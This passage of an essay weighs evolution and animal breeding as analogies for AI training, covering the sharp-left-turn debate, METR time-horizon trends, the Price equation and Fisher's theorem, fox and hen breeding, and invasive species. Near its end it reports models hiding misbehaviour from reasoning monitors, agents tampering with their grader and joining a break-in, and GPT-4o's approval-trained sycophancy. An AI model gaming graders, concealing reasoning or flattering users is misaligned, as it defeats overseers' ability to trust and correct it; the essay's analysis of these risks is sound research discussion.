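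On these figures, culture overtakes selection once it preserves more than about a billionth of what people learn. Brains could therefore improve for a very long time with little visible result, and progress could then speed up enormously without any sudden change in the brain. The estimate is crude because it counts a half-second of learning and a generation of selection as equal steps. Pope thinks the brain's steps are probably more effective, which would widen the gap.

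AI training never had this bottleneck, because gradient descent stores what is learned in the network's weights at every step. Developers usually train a new model from scratch, which discards the computation used to train older ones. But each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + …, or one ninth, of the newest model's total. Recovering all of that computation would add about 11%.

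Pope argues that a developer could repeat what happened to humans only by building a learner inside the training process, giving it an objective that ignores human values, devoting billions of times more optimization to it than to the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, which gives other manufacturers no reason to expect their own cars to explode.

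Pope's conclusion depends on having identified the right cause of culture's sudden growth, and the biology is less settled than the argument suggests. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults, so the bottleneck on passing learning between generations was never complete. Language, fire and trade may have mattered as much as the amount of learning people passed on. If one invention, such as language, set off the rest, an AI might also come across something that suddenly makes its existing abilities far more useful.

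### Whether AI could open a similar gap

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by seeking out training data that gives it new skills. But he doesn't expect either to make use of a huge amount of previously wasted learning, as culture did, and he thinks people could run experiments along the way.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz replies that both routes closely resemble culture. An AI that improves AI training is like a person who works out how to teach other people, and an AI that gathers its own training data is like a parent who prepares lessons for a child. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, with many copies running at high speed, Mowshowitz sees no reason research should not become orders of magnitude faster. He argues that a change that took a few years would be "a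 sharp enough left turn", given that farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones for centuries.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), argues that Pope explains only part of how culture works. People have to pass ideas on, but they also have to select the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Language models had already absorbed human ideas in bulk when Byrnes wrote, but the public ones could not permanently revise what they knew after spotting a mistake. An AI that could do this in every field might move far beyond human knowledge, so the gap that Pope considers closed could open again.

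Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether the human case is evidence at all. Mowshowitz argues that everyone would have been reassured if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued fitness, so what actually happened should be at least somewhat worrying. Pope replies with a probability argument in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay. Suppose someone starts with even odds that some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns, and such a feature would have made the human one certain. If the human sharp left turn had only a 1% chance without that feature, observing it raises the probability of the feature to 99%. If it was certain even without the feature, because lost learning fully explains it, the probability stays at 50%. Pope takes the second view and considers Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible. Someone who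 is only fairly confident in Pope's explanation should still count the human case as weak evidence for Soares's view.

### Task length from 2019 to 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each task's length to a model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, when the best horizon was about 50 minutes and horizons had been doubling every seven months since 2019. More recently they have doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues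 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks in November 2026 and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

AI capabilities have grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a clear acceleration to 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But the growth rate has less than doubled, whereas Pope credits culture with a 100,000-fold speed-up. Although the two figures measure different things, AI progress has not yet shown anything like the break that separated humans from other apes.

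The choice of measure affects how smooth the growth looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon can therefore grow in a burst because tasks across a range of lengths are about equally hard for AI. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

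Soares's forecast is about general ability, but most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports much weaker results when METR tried tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Pope's view that AI can teach itself most where it can reliably tell good work from bad, as in chess or formal proof. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in everyday work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

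### AI research done by AI

One of Pope's two routes to rapid progress is now in use. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

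The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. The evidence for continuing acceleration comes from the unreleased models, so outsiders cannot fully check whether progress has been smooth.

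Future growth depends on whether each doubling of ability makes the next one faster. Suppose ability doubles in four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, ability grows 32-fold in 20 months. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 20 months, so growth would explode until something else limited it. The first three doublings take 12 months in the first case and just under 10 in the second, a difference that could easily be lost in noisy data.

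Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. Because of METR's findings, he now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he considers runaway growth afterwards only moderately more likely than before. A twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of the claim that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra AI labour, though the shortage could still become a limit later.

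The record to late 2026 supports Pope's view on speed. AI has improved through a series of models that people could test, and the clearest source of acceleration is one he named, not hidden potential like the kind human culture released. But Mowshowitz's forecast of a transformation within a few years could still come true, and Pope's argument about evolution gives no reason to rule it out.

### Whether alignment would fail at the same time

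Pope stresses that a sharp left turn requires alignment to break as well as fast progress. To test how likely that is, he lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to balance a model's size against its training data. He does not expect any of the advances to make any of the techniques useless, even though the researchers who made the advances were not trying to preserve the techniques. Mowshowitz replies that these techniques and advances all involve systems of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones.

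The claim about goals does not depend on sudden progress. As Byrnes points out, human discoveries created options that natural selection had never tested. People would have had the same options if the discoveries had taken ten times as long, and an AI that gained new options gradually could go wrong in the same way. Slower progress would help mainly by giving developers more time to notice and correct the problem.

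Pope answers that each person's brain learns afresh from that person's own experience, so comparing ancestral and modern behaviour means comparing two separate training runs, not one trained mind in two settings. This does not reassure Mowshowitz, because it makes a mind's goals depend on the details of its training, which developers change with every new model. Pope does not find that alarming, since a system's goals have to come from its training in any case.

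Time horizons and research speed cannot settle this, because they do not measure models' goals. Soares also said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that smarter chimpanzees would be more willing than smarter squirrels to give up hunger for the sake of fitness. Both sides therefore expect well-behaved models before any sharp left turn, which makes the forecast hard to test early. Soares said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He also allowed that AI might pass some threshold of ability without a sharp left turn, but he did not specify the threshold.

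## Whether natural selection has an objective

Soares's forecast, like the rest of the misalignment argument, assumes that natural selection optimized human ancestors for fitness, while open-endedness researchers hold that evolution had no objective. Both sides can be partly right, because evolution had no chosen product or plan but did apply a steady pressure. "Objective" can also mean a fixed score that a process keeps raising, as gradient descent keeps lowering a measured error. It is harder to say whether evolution had an objective in this sense. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published a theorem that seemed to show that fitness is such a score, and biologists have argued about its meaning ever since.

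### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Fisher's theorem follows from a more general equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Price's equation gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026) derives both results in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* before turning to AI systems.

Divide a population into types. Type n makes up a share xₙ of the population, has fitness fₙ and has a trait value zₙ, such as its height. Write ⟨f⟩ for the mean fitness. Then:

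1. Types with above-average fitness gain ground. After selection, the share of type n is sₙ = xₙfₙ/⟨f⟩.
2. Mutation can make offspring differ from their parents. If z′ₙ is the average trait value among the offspring of type n, the new mean of the trait is Σ sₙz′ₙ. The old mean was Σ xₙzₙ.
3. The new mean minus the old one equals Σ (sₙ − xₙ)zₙ + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ).
4. The first of these sums is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. It is positive when fitter types have more of the trait.

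The result is the Price equation:

change in mean z = Cov(f/⟨f⟩, z) + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

The covariance is the effect of selection, and the remaining sum is the effect of mutation. To get Fisher's theorem, take fitness itself as the trait and assume that there is no mutation. The mutation term is then zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which leaves:

change in mean fitness = Var(f)/⟨f⟩

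A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean should rise by 0.25/1.5, or 0.167. Counting offspring gives the same answer. The better type leaves twice as many offspring, so its share grows to two thirds, and the new mean is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 1.667. A generation later it is 1.8. As the worse type disappears, the mean approaches 2 and stops rising, because no variation remains for selection to act on.

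### How mutation can lower fitness

The resemblance to optimizing a score depends on the theorem's assumptions. Suppose that 40% of the better type's offspring mutate into the worse type, an extreme rate that makes the effect easy to see. Selection still adds 0.167 to the mean in the first generation, but mutation subtracts ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.267, so mean fitness falls from 1.5 to 1.4. It eventually settles at 1.2. If the rate were 60%, the better type would die out, because each member would leave only 0.8 unmutated offspring, compared with 1 for the worse type.

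Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest". Imagine fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points are similar genotypes. On a tall, narrow peak, most mutations send offspring down into low fitness. On a lower, broader hill, most mutants do nearly as well as their parents. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate of a population that lives around one peak:

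λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + v + √(v² + 4v)))^(d/2)

Here f_max is the fitness at the very top, and d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary. The ratio v is the variance of mutations divided by the squared width of the peak, so a high v means that mutations are large compared with the peak. Take d = 2 and compare two cases:

- A narrow peak has height 2 and v = 4. Its growth rate is 2 × 2/(2 + 4 + 5.66), or about 0.34.
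- A hill ten times as wide has height 1.2 and v = 0.04. Its growth rate is 1.2 × 2/(2 + 0.04 + 0.40), or about 0.98.

Both figures are below 1, but only their ratio affects which population takes over. The population on the hill multiplies almost three times as fast per generation, so it takes over, even though its fittest members are much less fit than the fittest on the peak. Claus Wilke and colleagues named the effect in 2001 after observing it in Avida's self-copying programs, and Harris cites a 2007 experiment that confirmed it in viruses.

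Mutation alone does not rule out a fixed score, because selection in this landscape still favours a single quantity, the long-run growth rate λ. Evolution can still be treated as an optimizer if λ replaces immediate fitness, but only while the landscape does not change.

### How rivals change the landscape

If mean fitness had been rising since life began, and fitness meant how fast a population grows, shark populations would grow far faster now than they did in the Triassic, over 200 million years ago, which nobody believes. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) explains how fitness can keep improving without populations growing faster.

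Suppose a flask has room for two million bacteria and starts with a million of an ancestral strain and a million of an evolved strain that is 70% fitter. After one round of competition, there are 1,259,260 evolved bacteria and 740,740 ancestors, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Eventually the ancestral strain disappears. From then on, each evolved bacterium on average just replaces itself, as each ancestor did before the evolved strain appeared. The 70% improvement was relative to a rival that no longer exists. Similarly, Lenski's evolved *E. coli* generally outnumbered their ancestors when the two grew together, but produced fewer cells than the ancestors when each grew alone.

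Competition can even make a whole population worse off. Suppose a bush among other bushes leaves 10 seedlings. A mutant with a trunk shades its neighbours and leaves 12, so trees spread. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and spend energy on wood, and each leaves only 6. A bush among trees would leave 3, so the trees stay. Kokko separates two parts of such a change:

- The new type's advantage in the old surroundings: 12 − 10 = +2.
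- The harm from the surroundings that the new type creates: 6 − 12 = −6.

The total is −4. The derivation of Fisher's theorem above assumed that each type has a constant fitness, so it does not cover this case. Price proposed in 1972 that Fisher had meant only a partial change in mean fitness, which leaves out effects like the −6. On that reading, the theorem holds exactly for any population that meets some minimal conditions.

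Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that selection itself can lower fitness. He rejects the interpretation that selection always pushes fitness up while something else, such as a worsening environment, pulls it down. Selection made trees common, and their abundance caused the harm, so the harm is an effect of selection too. Birch also cites a 1964 model by the statistician Patrick Moran in which mean fitness falls even though each genotype's fitness is constant. This can happen because parents pass on genes in new combinations, and a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it alongside different genes.

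Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, worked out exactly when a fixed score exists. Let ρ(X, E) be the fitness of a type X in surroundings E, on a scale where zero means that its numbers hold steady. Evolution optimizes something only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

ρ(X, E) always has the same sign as ψ(X) + φ(E)

For selection to have an objective, one number, ψ, must sum up the type and another, φ, must sum up its surroundings E, so that the type spreads when ψ + φ is positive and holds steady when it is zero. An established type R holds steady in the surroundings it creates, so there φ(E) = −ψ(R). A newcomer X can spread only if ψ(X) is greater than ψ(R), so selection keeps raising ψ. This happens, for example, when every type depends on one food and the type that can survive on the least of it wins.

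Some bacteria violate the condition. Those that make both a poison and its antidote kill defenceless neighbours and take over. Bacteria that make only the antidote then do better, because they don't use resources to make the poison. Once no bacteria make the poison, making the antidote wastes resources too, so defenceless bacteria spread until those that make the poison can return. A score ψ would have to rise at every step of this cycle and still end where it began, which is impossible.

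Metz and colleagues conclude that evolution optimizes only when the feedback between organisms and their surroundings is particularly simple. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) cite earlier work with a similar conclusion, that evolution usually does not optimize any property of the population when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Birch suggests abandoning the search for a universal rule and asking, for each trait, whether the conditions for optimization held.

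### Target or measure

Kaj Sotala brought this objection to AI researchers in 2023 in his essay on genetic fitness, the source of the dark moth example. The essay, alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, argues that the target of selection is the trait itself and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours it.

Sotala imagines breeding moths for pale wings. In a group of 100, all the pale moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each copy of the gene for pale wings then leaves 45 copies on average, while each copy of the gene for dark wings leaves 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and these two figures measure how strongly the breeding favoured them, so it would be odd to say the breeder was optimizing for fitness. Sotala argues that the calculation is the same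 if birds do the selecting. When soot blackened English cities, selection favoured dark moths, and when the air became cleaner it favoured pale ones again. *Concepts of fitness and selection* likewise treats fitness, under each of four common definitions, as a measure of the intensity of selection, and holds that the basic theory of evolution can be stated without it.

Sotala draws a mildly hopeful lesson. If fitness was never evolution's target, humans did not abandon that target. Selection favoured particular traits, such as caring for children, which most people still do. Those who have few or no children are acting on other evolved desires, and foragers limited their families long before modern contraception. An AI trained for one unchanging purpose might therefore keep to it even better than humans have kept to theirs. Sotala calls this weak evidence and is wary of any reasoning by analogy.

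A commenter called leogao accepted most of the biology but made two objections:

- Wing colour did not change at random. Breeders can pick either colour and then arrange for it to succeed. In the wild, soot decided which colour helped moths to survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer to what selection favoured than any colour is.
- AI training can have a shifting target too. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by competing with one another. A program such as AlphaGo may first earn rewards for a tactic that beats weak opponents, and stop earning them when its opponents learn to defend. The argument for misalignment never required a fixed target. It requires only that a drive which once produced the selected result stops producing it in new conditions.

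Sotala replied that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria were selected first for making poison and later against it. But this compares a goal with a tactic. Making poison is like playing a particular opening in Go, and leaving more descendants is like winning. Selection for leaving more descendants was as constant as AlphaGo's reward. Evolution still differs from Go in that successful organisms change the environment for the next round of competition, whereas the rules of Go fix what counts as a win.

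In the same exchange, Sotala accepted the weak claim that a drive may stop serving its original function when conditions change. Sotala rejected the stronger claim that human behaviour now has almost nothing to do with what selection favoured, and that we should therefore expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable too. Sotala argued that most human drives still work much as they did. leogao answered that the weak claim is enough, because an old drive can lead to entirely new actions. For example, people have always feared disease, but they became able to eradicate smallpox only recently. This example did not alarm Sotala, since an ancient human would have understood why anyone wanted to eradicate the disease.

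Whether natural selection has a fixed score matters less to the argument for misalignment than the heated dispute suggests. In the comments on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, one reader doubts that any real claim about alignment depends on the answer, and another points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on the claim that evolution failed to pass on its target. But their argument requires only a steady pressure towards leaving descendants and a mind that wants something else, and both existed whether or not the pressure amounted to a score.

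Sotala's hope for AI also depends on developers being able to select for caring about people as such. But developers can reward only what a system does, so they face the problem of the maze with red doors, and keeping the criterion constant does not solve it.

### In what sense evolution was objective-free

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, call evolution a search without an objective because it is not searching for any final organism. The mathematics does not contradict this. They answer the objection that reproduction was the objective by arguing that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells, so what looks like progress was a move away from that objective.

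This reply compares types that do not compete with each other, such as elephants and bacteria. Fitness is relative to the other types in a population, so a slow breeder can be the fittest type in its own population. The comparison does show that evolution was not increasing the speed of reproduction across all of life, as it would have been if that speed were its fixed objective.

A more careful version of the idea replaces the score with a threshold. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe surviving and making a copy of oneself as the minimal criterion for life on Earth. In Chromaria, Soros and Stanley's artificial world, a creature meets the criterion by planting itself somewhere with colours similar to its own.

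A threshold helps explain why so many ways of life coexist, but it leaves out competition among the organisms that meet it. In Sotala's polluted city, pale moths met the threshold and still became rare. *Creativity in Evolution* allows for both coexistence and competition. In artificial worlds where programs compete for limited memory or processing time, there is no predefined goal, but selection favours whichever programs outcompete the others present at the time.

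Evolution therefore had no objective in the sense that it had no specified product and no single score for ranking every organism, but it did have an explicit incentive. A programmer who removes the objective from a search without adding another pressure has not copied evolution. The maze robots whose parents were chosen at random show how badly such a search can do.

Selection for higher fitness does not explain how new traits arise either. In the population with fitnesses of 1 and 2, selection used up the variation within a few generations and could then produce no further change. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) criticises the usual account of selection and fitness for helping people to analyse evolution but not to program it. Fisher's theorem supports this criticism, since it applies equally to a population about to evolve a major new trait and to one about to stagnate.

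Changing surroundings may supply part of what is missing. In lecture slides also titled *When does evolution Optimise?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann point out that a constant fitness landscape would allow no diversification. But change is not enough, because the bacteria that gain and lose their poison face changing conditions forever without evolving anything new. For open-ended search, the changes must also create new opportunities, as trees did for vines.

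### Gene, individual or species

The claim that humans are "misaligned with evolution" is incomplete without a standard for what would have counted as alignment. There are at least three possible standards, and they can conflict.

For a gene, success means becoming more common than rival versions. This can harm the animal that carries it. In house mice, a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype gets into about 90% of a male carrier's offspring instead of the usual half, although males that inherit two copies are typically sterile or die before birth. If some of a person's genes spread at the expense of the others, that person can't be aligned with all of them at once.

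Alignment writers usually consider the inclusive fitness of individuals, and most people achieve less of it than they could. But even perfectly effective selection would not make every individual as fit as possible. Sickle-cell anaemia, which Birch mentions, is an example. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, which keeps the gene common where malaria is widespread. When two such people have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and have the disease. Low fitness is therefore not enough to show misalignment. Stronger evidence is that people knowingly turn down chances to raise their fitness.

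Cannell prefers to judge by the species because there are so many humans, though the trees are a further reason to doubt that selection favoured large populations. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with TechneMarke, he gives another reason to look at whole populations, which is that a species can do well even when few of its members aim at fitness. Their differing motives partly cancel out. He expects the same of a world with many AI systems, each slightly aligned with people. He concedes that the comparison would fail if a single AI suddenly took over, since nothing would then average out its particular goals.

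The dialogue led TechneMarke to stop calling humans misaligned with evolution, while keeping the argument about AI. A utility function, in TechneMarke's sense, ranks possible futures. Evolution has none, and neither does a program that searches for faster chip layouts, although both produce highly unusual results. Cannell disagrees, because he counts any process that reliably pushes the world in one direction as an optimizer with a utility function. TechneMarke proposes two terms in place of "misaligned":

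- An agent is *selection-misaligned* with a process if the process selected for one thing and the agent pursues another. Humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage.
- An agent is *values-misaligned* with its maker if the maker also has goals and the agent tramples on them. This cannot happen between humans and evolution, because evolution has no goals to trample on.

AI developers could face both problems. Their training process applies a criterion, as natural selection did, but the developers also care about the future and can change the criterion when they dislike the results. Human evolution is evidence only about selection-misalignment, because nobody could notice that human motives were diverging from fitness and select differently, as an animal breeder can.

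## Dogs, foxes and hens bred for human purposes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better model of AI training than wild evolution is. The breeding comparison is also easier to check, because some breeders stated a goal in advance and recorded how close they came to it.

### Christiano's argument from breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) answers Yudkowsky's long list of reasons for expecting AI to end in disaster. One of his 27 disagreements is that natural selection is "a relatively weak analogy" for machine learning, chiefly because people can deliberately shape the training.

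Natural selection included no test of whether human ancestors would still pursue fitness in a world with contraceptives. AI developers can run such tests. For example, if they suspect that an agent in a maze is chasing red things instead of doors, they can put blue doors in the maze. Christiano thinks that if humans had been bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at abilities far beyond those of anyone alive.

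The second claim assumes that the breeders keep up with the abilities of what they breed. Christiano expects AI developers to do this by using systems nearly as capable as the one in training to help supervise it.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies the argument to dogs. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves, less of the stress hormone cortisol, and a stronger response to human faces from oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Dogs don't try to maximise their fitness any more than humans do, but people never bred them for that. People bred them to behave well around humans, and most dogs do, although The Common Reader's *Breeding Tells* cites an estimate of 4.5 million dog bites a year in the United States, which has roughly 90 million dogs. The reply also expresses doubt that a superintelligent dog would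 be safe, since it might replace people with ideal owners who had more time to play.

### Tame foxes

Nobody recorded how wolves became dogs. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began trying to repeat the process with silver foxes in Novosibirsk, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut described the results in 1999.

The experiment started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the pups were about seven months old, the staff sorted them into three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. The staff did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that differences in tameness would mainly reflect genes. They let no more than about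 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed.

By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human company that Belyaev's team added an "elite" class for them. These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. A separate line bred for aggression became more hostile.

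Ecoffet and colleagues cite the foxes, along with dogs, as evidence that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. Foxes had not evolved to suit people, but a few decades of selection for one clear trait made most of the selected line friendly.

At least some of the famous side effects of Belyaev's fox experiment seem to be older than the experiment. In the popular account, which The Common Reader repeats, Belyaev selected only for tameness, but the foxes also developed curled tails, mottled coats and shorter noses. If that were right, it would be a reason to worry that training an AI for one trait might change others. In 2020, Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and two colleagues traced the founders' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes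 there, some with white patches. Trut had said from the start that the founders came from a fur farm, but many retellings treated them as wild. Lord and colleagues did not dispute that the selected foxes became much tamer.

The founders' history also makes the speed of the change less surprising. About a tenth of the farm foxes were already fairly calm around people, so Belyaev could start with an existing disposition and make it stronger and more common. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* makes a similar objection to the thought experiment about humans. Breeding friendly humans might be easy because friendly humans already exist, whereas nobody has seen an aligned superhuman AI. The objection is weaker for today's language models, which can already imitate the kind characters in human writing, so developers also have a friendly disposition to strengthen. It is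 less clear that this disposition would survive in a system far more capable than any person in that writing.

### Hens selected singly or by the cage

Belyaev could measure almost exactly what he wanted. Egg producers have more trouble doing this, because a hen can lay more eggs at the expense of the hens around her. Suppose nine hens share a cage and each lays 200 eggs a year. One becomes a bully and takes food from the rest, which raises her own total to 220 and lowers each of theirs by 10. A breeder who picks the best layer picks the bully, even though the cage now produces 1,740 eggs instead of 1,800. If all nine hens of the next generation are bullies, each gains 20 eggs but loses 80 because of the other eight, so each lays 140.

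William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University in Indiana, tried selecting whole cages instead. In an experiment that he reported in 1996, he housed the daughters of each cockerel together, with untrimmed beaks, and then bred from all the birds in a cage or from none of them. The effect was large and fast:

| | Second generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
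| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |
| Chance that a living hen laid on a given day | 52% | 68% |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens that would otherwise have died. Fourth-generation hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone.

Muir and James Craig also compared these birds with a commercial strain, which breeders had selected for the egg output of individual hens. In cages of twelve, 89% of the commercial hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 20% of Muir's. The strains had different ancestors, so the method of selection may not explain the whole difference.

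The commercial breeders' mistake was closer to reward hacking than to inner misalignment, because they rewarded the wrong thing. AI developers have made similar mistakes. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic as a direct result of training on human approval. An answer can win approval by flattering the user, just as a hen can lay more by starving her neighbours. Muir's results are encouraging in one respect, since a better measure fixed most of the problem within a few generations. But he had to know what was wrong with the old measure, and the problem was easy to notice because hens were dying.

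### Traits that breeders do not see

Another member of the institute's staff, stressing that this was a personal view, has answered the breeding argument using the example of tigers. A tiger's orange coat stands out against green leaves to humans, but deer cannot easily tell orange from green, so their eyesight selected for stripes in tigers but not for green fur. In the same way, developers' tests shape an AI only in the respects that the tests detect, and the rest can turn out strangely. Dog breeders start with a familiar animal that varies in familiar ways, and even they ended up with bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe. A neural network can vary in many more ways, most of which nobody understands.

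This is a good reason to expect surprises, but not to expect them to be dangerous. Developers can also add tests when they discover a blind spot, whereas deer cannot decide to look for orange. The argument is much stronger if developers cannot test for some blind spots in time.

In a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky rejects the hope of solving the problem by "twiddling systems weak enough to be passively safe" and expecting their good behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones. The foxes in Novosibirsk were all weaker than the people who fed them, so the experiment could not show what a tame fox would do if it had power over people. Harms similarly thinks that current AI models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. This is the institute's best reply to Christiano, because it identifies a situation that no breeder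 has tested. Christiano would answer that developers can approach dangerous ability gradually, using each generation of AI to help check the next. That could work if the step to dangerous ability is small and the AIs doing the checking are honest.

Breeders are also cleverer than their animals. A fox doesn't know it is being graded, so it can't plan to behave well only until the grading stops. Humans could, and *Critical review* suggests that people in Christiano's imaginary programme might learn to game its tests. AI systems have begun to do so. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models whenever their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. In an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to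 understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

Breeders judge an animal mainly by its behaviour. AI developers have the advantage of seeing partly inside their models, but better inspection would not solve a problem that Harms raises, which is that selection on human approval can be no better than the people who give it. If slave owners had trained an AI on their approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery.

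### Cane toads and killer bees

Fox and hen breeders worked with animals in closed cages. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast the breeders' success with two attempts to change a whole ecosystem, where people could choose what to release but could not control what happened next.

In 1935 Australian scientists brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland and released their young, hoping that they would eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, many of which stayed out of reach high on the plants, and they poisoned predators that tried to eat them, such as quolls, lizards and snakes. They also evolved as they spread, because the fastest toads ended up together at the edge of the invasion and bred with one another. By the 2000s, toads at the front had longer legs than those behind them, and the front was advancing about 50 kilometres a year,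 up from about 10 in the early decades.

The "killer bees" began as a breeding project. The geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybee queens to Brazil in 1956 to breed a bee that would make more honey in the tropics than European bees did. The next year, 26 colonies escaped after someone removed the screens that kept the queens in their hives. Their descendants interbred with local bees, spread through most of South and Central America, and reached Texas in 1990. They defend their nests in large numbers and have killed hundreds of people. Brazilian beekeepers eventually learned to handle them and now value them for their honey. Kerr got the honey production he wanted, but only after he had lost control of the bees' other traits.

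Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that we should be humble about predicting how an intervention will affect a complex ecology. Kerr's bees also show how breeding can turn into natural selection. While the queens were behind screens, Kerr could reject an aggressive colony. After they escaped, a colony's temper mattered only insofar as it affected how well the colony survived and multiplied. AI systems in a market may resemble caged animals, or they may already be closer to the escaped bees.

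### Natural selection or domestication in the AI market

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection is already acting on AI because Lewontin's three conditions hold: models differ, new versions inherit much from old ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to hand more decisions to whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality. He calls an AI selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it is malicious.

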